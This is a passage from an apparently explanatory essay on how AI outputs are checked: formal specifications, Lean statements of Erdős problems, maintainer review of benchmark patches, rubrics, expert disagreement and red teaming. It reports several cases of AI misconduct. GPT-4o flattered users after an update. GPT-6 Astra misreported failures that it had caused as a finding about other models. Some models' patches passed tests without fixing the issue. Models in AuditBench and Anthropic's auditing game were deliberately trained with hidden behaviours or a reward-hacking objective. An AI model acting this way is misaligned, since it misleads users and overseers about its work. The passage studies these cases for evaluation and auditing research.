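An agent that could see the developers' fix and the hidden tests wrote each specification. The fixed code then had to pass verification, while the original faulty code and most copies of the fixed code with one small planted change had to fail. Adversarial auditors, also language models, searched for correct code that the specification rejected and incorrect code that it allowed. Another auditor tried to reconstruct the fix from the specification, to check that the specification didn't give it away.

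The researchers then gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. In every condition, it had access to the issue and the project's code and could run the project's existing tests, but it never had access to the hidden tests. In some conditions, they gave it more than this.

| What the model also had | Tasks whose patch passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
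| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

The model did no better when it verified its code against its own specification. A correct formal specification raised the average to 95.1%, and about a third of that gain came from learning which functions to change. The English version of that specification did at least as well on the hidden tests. As in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiments, the content of the rules seems to matter more than their form. Here, an agent that had seen the developers' fix supplied the content.

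Ma and colleagues also had an auditor check each patch from the first condition that had passed the hidden tests, by looking for a new test that the developers' fix passed and the model's patch failed. The auditor rejected nearly a third of these patches, leaving only 58.2% of the tasks with an acceptable one. Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, because the auditor counted any difference from the developers' fix as an error, even where the issue does not specify the behaviour.

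This affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that only a formal specification closes the gap left by the tests. With a formal specification, 94.2% of patches on average passed both the tests and the verification. With the English one, 80.0% passed both the tests and the audit. But the first group had to satisfy the specification, while the second had to match the developers' fix on every input the auditor tried. A patch can meet a formal specification and still differ from the fix in behavior the specification doesn't cover.

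To find out why the model's own specifications did not help, the researchers had it write them from the issue and the code alone. Three auditors judged each specification, and about 56% won majority approval. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was covering only part of the behaviour the issue required, for example by describing one function when the repair involved several. In 13.1%, the specification ruled out the intended behaviour. It was rarely too weak about a function that it did describe (3.9%). Specification writers find omissions like the model's hard to notice, and a proof can't reveal them.

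When the model wrote both a specification and a patch, 92% of the specifications failed the audit if the patch was unsuccessful, compared with 51% if it was successful. Hard tasks may account for some of the difference, since they are likely to produce both bad patches and bad specifications.

The proofs in SWE-Proof also rest on assumptions. The project's code is in Python, but the proof is about a version written in the verifier's language, and language models judge whether the two correspond. The proof also relies on axioms about functions that the fix calls but does not change. The researchers tested these axioms by running the real functions on many inputs.

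### When the formal problem is a different problem

Mathematicians have met the same difficulty with the many problems Paul Erdős posed in the 20th century. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects them, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public library, maintained by Google DeepMind, that states these and other conjectures in Lean. AI systems try to prove the Lean versions, which sometimes differ from what Erdős meant.

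In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, proved Problem 124. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement before people got excited. Bloom replied that Erdős had posed two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version, from the original paper, remained open. The Lean statement also contained an unintended assumption, though the proof did not use it.

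The original text of Problem 728 left out a condition. It asks whether there are whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n*, with *a* and *b* both larger than ε*n*, such that *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)! and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by more than *C* log *n*. If ε is less than 1, a trivial solution is *a* = *b* = *n*. Both products are then *n*!*n*!, and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by *n*, which is more than *C* log *n* once *n* is large enough. The corrected statement makes ε small and limits the amount by which *a* + *b* exceeds *n* to a slightly larger multiple of log *n*.

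The website's wording was still vague on 4 January 2026, when Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle had a proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the proof settled one version of the problem and that it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version. The problem now counts as fully solved by AI.

An AI system helped expose the error in Problem 918, which concerns the number of colours needed to colour an infinite graph so that no two connected points share one. Erdős and a co-author wrote in 1968 that certain subgraphs should need *at most* a countably infinite number of colours. A 1969 paper by Erdős left out "at most", and so did a draft for DeepMind's library. DeepMind's prover AlphaProof then found a trivial solution to the draft, and commenters on the website found one for a slightly different reading.

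Alexeev and Mixon caught an error in the existing Lean statement of Erdős Problem 707 before proving anything. The problem concerns Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same difference. Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set extends to a "perfect difference set" modulo some number *v*, whose differences produce every nonzero remainder exactly once. The set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} is a counterexample. But the Lean statement allowed *v* = 0, and in Lean the integers modulo 0 are the integers themselves. Every finite Sidon set does extend to a perfect difference set in the integers, and the proof is fairly easy. An AI system working from that statement could have given a valid proof of it, and so the opposite answer to Erdős's question. Alexeev and Mixon added the condition *v* ≠ 0 and had ChatGPT prove that the conjecture is false.

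A larger run shows how often a result depends on how the problem is interpreted. An AI agent from DeepMind tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, which belong to seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven unambiguously solved. In one of the other three, the answer depends on what "density" means. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under a second, and the statement remains open under a third.

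By the time of the 2026 paper, contributors to Formal Conjectures had corrected 291 misstated problems.

| Source of the error | Example | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's syntax | A bracket in the wrong place | 9 |
| Lean's types and operators | Every coefficient of a polynomial had to be odd, including the endless zeros above its highest power | 103 |
| Misrendering the text | The Lean version left out a condition that the text contained | 140 |
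| Unwritten conventions | A question about sufficiently large numbers covered all numbers | 23 |
| Errors in repeating a problem | "At most" disappeared from Problem 918 | 15 |
| Mistakes in the original | Problem 728 had no upper limit | 1 |

In 252 cases, or 87%, the text was accurate and the error arose in translation, so carefully comparing the translation with the text could reveal it. In the other 39, even a word-for-word translation would have been wrong, and the reviewer had to know what the mathematician meant.

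### Checking the statement

People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every addition to DeepMind's library, but they still miss errors. A later audit of 100 statements from the library, drawn from solved problems, textbook results and simple tests, found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven were still valid problems of at least the same difficulty, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. An AI could get credit for an easier result only on the last three.

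For their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the 68 statements from this library and generated the other 18 with AI. Bloom then compared each generated statement with the original problem. The competing models did not influence the wording. Testa (2026), a practitioner, judges in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* that AI-written definitions and statements tend to contain more such errors than human-written ones, and that people usually notice quickly when one departs from its intended meaning, but gives no figures.

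Test lemmas, simple facts that must be provable if a definition is right, can check the definition without relying on someone to spot an error by reading it. DeepMind's library contains 2,144 of them. For the polynomials in the table, a suitable lemma would be that *x* + 1 has only odd coefficients. This is false under the faulty definition, so nobody could have proved it. But someone has to choose the right lemma. Alexeev and Mixon proved, as an extra check, that every perfect difference set is a Sidon set. That also holds for *v* = 0, so it would not have exposed the error in Problem 707, whereas a lemma that every perfect difference set is finite would have.

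DeepMind also has AlphaProof regularly try to prove and disprove the statements in the library. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misstated problems. These attempts work best when the mistake makes a problem easy, as in Problem 918. Language models look for subtler differences by comparing the Lean with the source text, and they pass possible discrepancies to a person. A reviewer can also compare the original with a translation of the Lean back into prose. The translator should not see the original or the file's comments, which may mention a condition that the code lacks. None of these comparisons can find a mistake in the source itself.

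A correct statement doesn't help if the prover can change it. A submission might prove a theorem that only resembles the right one, or redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, guards against both. It compiles the trusted statement and the submission separately, and requires the statement and every definition it depends on to be identical in both. It also rejects any axiom beyond Lean's standard three and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. On a public leaderboard from Lean, reviewers examine each new problem and Comparator checks the solutions.

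The safest statement to prove is one that other people wrote before the proof existed. In 2026 OpenAI proved that, under an outside force, solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. The Lean version of the proof uses the statement already in DeepMind's library, changing only technical details such as notation, so the company announcing the result did not write the statement it proved.

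### What people had to check in the largest proofs

Anthropic's agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, far more than anyone could review. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote and proved the 29,511 theorems behind it, and usually checked each other's statements before proving them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that it held in a certain case, and another found a counterexample by computing that case.

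A misstated lemma can waste time, but it can't make the final theorem wrong. Nobody can prove a false lemma, and if a lemma is true but too weak, the next step will fail. To trust the result, a reader has to check only the final statement and the definitions it uses. For Fermat's Last Theorem, these are little more than positive integers, addition and powers. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* adds that a comparator confirmed that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library. Anyone reusing one of the intermediate theorems has to check its statement too, since the agents proved several famous ones only in the special cases they needed.

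The classification of finite simple groups, another large formalisation of 2026, is much harder to state. The theorem lists all finite simple groups (the building blocks of all finite groups), including 26 exceptional cases called sporadic groups that each need their own definition. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presented a human-written Lean statement of the theorem long before a formal proof existed.

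Trying to prove the theorem would expose some mistakes in these definitions. If one described the wrong group, a real simple group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could succeed. But if a definition covered too many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2024), the mathematician Johan Commelin wanted people to write the theorem's statement by hand even if AI did the proofs.

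## Experts who judge by their own standards

A test or proof checks only the criteria someone wrote into it, but a practitioner who looks at finished work can also apply standards that nobody wrote down. A maintainer (someone who decides which changes enter an open-source project) may reject a working patch because it duplicates an existing function, or because its style will make the code hard to change later. The maintainer might never have listed these objections in advance, just as Bond and colleagues' students recognised many objectives they had failed to write down.

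### Maintainers and patches that pass the tests

In March 2026 Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how much such unwritten standards matter. They asked whether patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified would be good enough for the real projects.

Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's issues. Two of them maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

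The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, but in private copies of the projects. For each patch, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it was to being acceptable. Unlike in ordinary review, the projects' automated checks did not run on these old versions of the code, so the researchers told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. The researchers also asked them not to penalise a patch for lacking new tests, which made the models' patches easier to accept.

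The researchers did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. They mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, and they may have identified a few by guessing from the style or recognising an old change.

This precaution matters because reviewers treat AI code differently when they know its source. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed automated checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower than the human one and only 21 rated it higher. The survey measured what people said they would do, and wanting an explanation for AI code may be reasonable. But if METR's maintainers had known the source, it would have been hard to tell whether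 their judgements reflected that caution or the quality of the patches.

### Adjusting for good patches that reviewers reject

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. A raw acceptance rate would therefore make the models look worse than they are. METR divided each model's rate by 0.68, so a model got an adjusted score of 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. The test scores needed no adjustment, because every human patch passed the tests.

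METR reports an average gap between tests and maintainers of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. The averages in the last row below follow from those gaps.

| Patches | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged human patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| AI patches, average of five models | about 57.7% | about 22.8% | about 33.5% |

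Maintainers accepted about four in ten of the AI patches that passed the tests, or almost six in ten after the adjustment. In METR's summary, roughly half of the passing patches were unfit to merge.

Dividing by 0.68 is correct if the maintainers reject 32% of acceptable patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. Let *q* be the share of a model's patches that are really acceptable and *a* the share of bad patches that maintainers let through. The share they accept is then

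0.68*q* + *a*(1 − *q*)

If reviewers accept 34% of the patches and never accept a bad one (*a* is zero), *q* is 50%. If they accept one bad patch in ten, *q* is 41%. The adjustment could therefore be too generous to the models. It could also be too harsh, if reviewers particularly dislike the way models write code for reasons unrelated to the code's usefulness.

The 68% comes from 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in that figure. A standard 95% interval for it runs from about 55% to 81%. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be about 16 to 30 points, which is substantial even at the low end.

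METR also tried a more lenient criterion, which a patch met if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met it, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

### Why the maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections by their most serious cause. Some patches contained bugs or did not fix the reported problem. Others fixed it but broke something else in the project. The rest worked, but the code was too verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

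The kinds of failure differed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 often produced patches with no problem worse than poor code quality where earlier models had failed the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

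Only the complaints about quality depend mainly on unwritten standards. A better test could have caught a patch that breaks other code, and the maintainer found the fault without one. The 24-point gap therefore includes both matters of taste and errors that any user would object to.

METR assumed that a patch that failed the tests would also fail review. Maintainers reviewed a small set of failing patches and found a valid one for 1 of 27 issues, but the researchers had not chosen that set at random. OpenAI found many overly strict tests in the benchmark, so METR may have counted some good patches as ones that would fail review.

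The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest each had one reviewer, the difference might come from the projects or from how strict those two people were.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises the work. Better instructions might have fixed many of the complaints about style. The test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but this trend depended on which models METR included.

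### Professional standards and newer models

Later studies have applied professional standards to newer models, though on different kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. Yet Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back on every task.

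In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. Its report would have satisfied a checklist that required an experiment, a result and an interpretation, but a researcher who knows how such experiments go wrong would suspect that the length limit had caused the failures.

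Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including these two, and found that none met the standard for employees.

The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the share of AI deliverables judged at least as good rose from 2.5% for the best agent at the index's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Models are meeting professional standards more often, but neither set of tasks measures how METR's gap has changed.

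An expert's acceptance does not prove that work is good. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 AI-written changes and 5,044 human-written ones merged into the same open-source projects during the same period. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the AI changes. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of AI changes would. The difference might reflect harder or larger tasks as well as defects that reviewers missed.

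### Turning judgment into a rubric

Experts are too slow and expensive to review every output, so developers often ask them to write a rubric that a model can apply. The experts then have to explain reasons they often leave unstated in ordinary work. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined proposed changes that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work. The maintainers had closed most of them without comment, and some of the reasons they did give amounted to "looks AI to me". A rubric based on that objection would reject good code for its style.

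*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows how to collect reasons more carefully. In it, 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each conversation has its own rubric, and each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or unhelpful content. A model decides which criteria a response meets. The response's score is its total points divided by the maximum number of positive points.

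Suppose someone describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for urging an emergency call, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 5 for plain language. It deducts 8 for recommending an unsafe drug. A response that urges the call in plain language but recommends the drug scores (10 + 5 − 8)/20, or 35%.

A response that only urges the emergency call scores 50%, and so does one that asks about symptoms in plain language but never mentions an emergency. A doctor would hardly consider them equally good. Giving the emergency call more points would help, but with any simple total, a response can still make up for a serious fault with enough minor strengths. To prevent this, the rubric needs conditions that a response must meet whatever its total. Epoch's 65% shows the same problem, since work can earn a high share of the points and still be something nobody would accept.

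Once the rubric is fixed, a response gets no credit for good ideas and no penalty for harms that the rubric's writers did not foresee. The rubric can also become outdated when medical guidance changes. A physician reading the response can notice all of this, but a model checking it against the rubric is not instructed to look.

The GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses experts to grade models' work on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals created the tasks and produced their own deliverables. Other professionals from the same occupation compared these with the models' work without knowing which was which. Comparing the two lets a grader notice something valuable in one that is missing from the other, even if no rubric mentions it. An automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, while the professionals agreed with each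 other 71% of the time. These rates are close on average, but they don't show that the automated grader detects the same problems as the professionals.

A model can also write the rubric. In the nearest direct comparison, Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment on code, tests based on a model's own rules caught fewer than half as many bugs as tests based on human rules. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used model-written rubrics to train other models, and got better results when the model writing the rubrics could see a reference answer. In both cases, the model benefited from knowledge missing from the task description. Models can make an expert's criteria clearer and more consistent, but someone still has to supply the criteria a model would not think of.

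### Criteria that people discover while grading

Even an expert can't always supply grading criteria before seeing any outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for this problem. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria.

EvalGen, a research tool, suggests criteria for a model's outputs and writes automated checks for them. The user marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool selects the checks that best match those marks. Nine practitioners tried it. As they graded outputs, they added criteria for faults they had not expected and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs they had seen.

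For example, someone who asks for a "short summary" may at first think only of length. After reading a summary that gives a conclusion without its main exception, they add a rule to include exceptions. After reading one that lists twelve exceptions, they narrow the rule to those that would change a reader's decision. They could hardly have stated that final rule at the start, because it became clear to them only after they had seen both summaries.

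Where quality depends on judgment, the study gives good reason not to expect a complete rubric before the first output. But it covered only nine people using one tool, so it can't establish that this is true of every task. The rules for a valid ISBN, for example, exist before anyone grades a program that checks ISBNs.

An expert should grade some outputs before settling the rubric. They can write down the purpose and a provisional list of criteria, then grade a varied batch of outputs and record a reason for every rejection. Outputs from several sources are useful, since one may contain something that all the others lack. After revising the list, the expert has to regrade the early outputs, because their first grades were based on older criteria. The expert then needs new outputs to test whether the revised list works beyond the examples that shaped it.

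Drift can also lower a standard. A grader who has read fifty summaries without sources may stop expecting sources. Keeping the original statement of purpose and asking why each criterion changed help show whether the grader discovered a new requirement or gave up on an old one.

### When experts disagree

If two experts reach opposite verdicts, it is unclear whose standard the output should meet. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) faced this objection in *TASTE* when they tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research.

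Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety rated 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four of them rated each proposal from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two raters who had not discussed the proposal with them.

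| Judgments compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs of proposals | 77% |

The initial ratings agreed barely more often than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement. It rose only when the researchers kept only the judgments that people felt strongly about, and rose further when they kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points. The 77% is therefore an estimate for unusually clear cases, and experts would agree much less often on an ordinary pair. On the 50 final pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%.

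Claude Fable 5 matched the experts' labels on 60% of the final pairs, the best result of any model, and most other models' scores were indistinguishable from chance. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The models erred partly because they focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite the rubric's instruction not to. They had seen the rubric, but when both proposals answered the same question, that question still seemed to drive 42% of their predictions. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped only some models. Models often used them to learn which techniques a particular researcher liked, which is a poor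 substitute for the researcher's judgment.

A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers who served as judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. They had 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or six minutes per proposal, before the discussions. Their labels may reflect first impressions more than the judgment they would reach after a day's reading.

### Noise and real differences of standard

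An agreement rate alone can't show whether experts are making mistakes or want different things. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is really better and that every expert independently picks it with probability *p*. Two experts then agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

At 77% agreement, *p* is about 0.87. Even a perfect judge would match one expert's labels only 87% of the time, so 100% is the wrong target for a model. At 53% agreement, *p* is about 0.62, so the first ratings could still contain some useful information.

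Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but 87% of experts care most about a proposal's importance and 13% about its feasibility. On pairs of proposals where the two criteria conflict, two randomly chosen experts would again agree 77% of the time. Adding experts helps when the disagreement comes from noise, because a majority of three picks the better proposal about 95% of the time. When it comes from different standards, a larger panel only shows more reliably what most experts prefer.

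Asking each expert to judge the same outputs again, after enough time to forget them, can show whether experts disagree because of noise or because they apply different standards. If the cause is noise, they would disagree with themselves as often as with each other, whereas experts with different standards would repeat their own verdicts. Baig and colleagues did something similar with models by reversing the order of the two proposals. This moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, a change that is noise because order has nothing to do with quality.

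The reasons for disagreement are further evidence. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort these reasons. The last column below lists possible ways to settle each kind of disagreement.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
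| Unclear how far the proposal answers the question | 5% | A clearer question |
| One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Sharing that work |
| Different expectations about what would happen | 23% | Running the experiment |
| Different weights for importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | A decision about priorities |
| Other | 19% | – |

The first four causes account for 37% of the disagreements, and better information would remove most of them. But when expectations differ, two careful experts can disagree until someone obtains the result. A model could therefore predict experts' preferences badly and still predict results well.

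Only the difference in weights, about a fifth of the total, is clearly a difference of standard. Rereading won't settle whether importance should count for more than feasibility. Whoever will use the research has to decide, and the rubric should record that decision, which averaging the experts' scores would hide.

METR's 68% leaves the same question open. The maintainers thought the merged human patches were on average 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many rejections probably concerned small matters on which reviewers differ. But a project's standards can change after it merges a patch. METR divided the scikit-learn patches between the project's two maintainers, so their verdicts can't show how often both would have rejected the same patch. If both reviewed a shared sample, and reviewed part of it again later, the results would show how much of the 32% was noise.

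## Adversarial and red-team review

An adversarial reviewer has to produce a case in which the output, or the model behind it, fails somebody, whereas a physician grading an answer or a maintainer reviewing a patch has to decide whether the work is good enough. Two experts might disagree about whether the range function is robust, but a reviewer who types "-3-5" for a range of winter temperatures and gets a crash gives them a specific failure to discuss.

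The reviewer looks for an output that is in *V*, because it passes the existing checks, but not in *A*, because it doesn't serve the purpose. One such output shows that the criteria are incomplete. The reviewer also thinks of missing cases, which is the part of the work that authors do worst. A developer who overlooked negative numbers can easily judge that case once someone presents it.

Companies call a group of such reviewers a red team. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the practice to the military and describe its original purpose as critical thinking. They argue that with generative AI, the practice has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models and overlooks problems that arise when models, users and their surroundings interact.

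### From somebody's interests to a new criterion

Suppose a hospital uses a model to turn doctors' discharge notes into plain instructions for patients. The developer checks that the instructions name every medicine, give the right dose and avoid jargon. An adversarial review could go as follows.

1. Choose whose interests to represent. One reviewer takes the side of patients who already have medicines at home, and another takes the side of relatives who look after someone with dementia.
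2. Explore without the developer's checklist. The first reviewer writes notes for such patients and reads the results as they would. One note halves a daily dose from 10 mg to 5 mg. The instructions correctly say to take 5 mg, but they don't say to stop taking the 10 mg tablets that are still in the cupboard.
3. Produce a reproducible failure. The reviewer records the note, the instructions and the version of the model, then runs the same note ten times to see how often the warning is missing.
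4. Ask a third person to judge it. A pharmacist who works for neither side decides whether a patient could reasonably take both doses.
5. Add it to the criteria. The new rule should cover every changed dose, and the developer should test it on fresh notes. These should include patients with no earlier prescription, for whom a warning about old tablets would be an invented requirement.

The faulty instructions pass all three of the developer's checks. The reviewer found the problem by thinking about a particular patient's kitchen, and red teams seem to work in a similar way. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teams for generative AI, reports that they go beyond preset categories of harm and draw on knowledge of how people behave, from malicious users to vulnerable ones.

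Reproducing the failure matters because a plausible objection can win wide agreement and still be wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular security flaw, even though some of them were assigned to attack the claim. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. Checking unproven objections also takes time. The curl project, which makes a tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

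The third person is there because the other two have a stake in the answer. A reviewer whose job is to find failures may exaggerate a small one, and a developer with a deadline may dismiss a large one. (Who hires the red team can also affect what it looks for.)

### Scripts and open exploration

Many red teams work from a script, such as a list of harm categories or a set of ready-made scenarios. A script lets them repeat a test on the next model and compare the results. But whoever writes the script decides what counts as a failure, and if that person is the developer, the review again uses the specification author's own categories. *Organization Matters* describes how teams that defend a system often learn the categories in advance and strengthen the system against them, so tests of those categories find less.

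Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic originally built, automates this kind of review. One model writes scenarios and holds conversations with the model under test, and another scores the conversations against a fixed rubric. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool comes with more than 170 starting scenarios, and users can write their own.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an investigator does when it begins with the results of such a script. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it. In some runs the agent could also read the results of Petri conversations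 based on the standard scenarios.

| Hidden behaviour | Found by questioning alone | Found with Petri's results as well |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% of runs | 30.9% of runs |

The script helped with one behaviour and hurt with another. Most of its scenarios gave a model chances for serious sabotage, which few of the hidden behaviours involved. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the others. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. The mechanics who saw a shortened fault tree made the same kind of mistake.

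These results suggest exploring first and running the script afterwards, since each approach found behaviours that the other missed, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not test that order. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, a 2026 paper on dividing the work between people and AI, cites earlier studies of red teaming in which automation widened coverage but lacked the context to recognise real-world harm.

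### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how one failure got past its checks. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

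The update had gone through several kinds of review:

- Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Safety evaluations looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, along with the model's answers in high-stakes situations such as questions about suicide.
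- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI did not track sycophancy in any of the evaluations it used to approve a launch. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the launch process. OpenAI also had not told the staff who tried the model to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

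OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few people's unease, and it relied on the numbers and released the update. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's most general published specification of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The omission was in the tests that were supposed to represent that document. Adding users to the A/B test would not have fixed this, because people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for the update, and believes this helped cause the problem. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blames paying too much attention to short-term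 feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The testers had noticed something that the metrics missed, but they had only a feeling, which is easy to overrule. An adversarial reviewer would have had to support it with a concrete example, such as a conversation in which someone announces a rash decision and the model applauds it. A third person could then have checked that conversation against the Model Spec. We can't know whether this would have stopped the release. OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so this incident doesn't show how much weight such doubts deserve in general.

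OpenAI announced afterwards that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to treating behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, plan a trial phase for volunteers before some releases, and publish known limitations with each update. The sycophancy evaluations should catch a repeat of this failure, but the commitment to act on qualitative evidence matters more for catching failures that nobody has named yet.

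### Auditors who look for a planted flaw

OpenAI learned about its omission from public use. Researchers can test a review more safely by giving reviewers a model in which someone else has planted a flaw. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an experiment, which they called an auditing game, in March 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective related to reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing what the score is meant to reward). Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues report.

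A team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that can start fresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the same game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. When Anthropic ran many of them in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the figures may overstate their ability.

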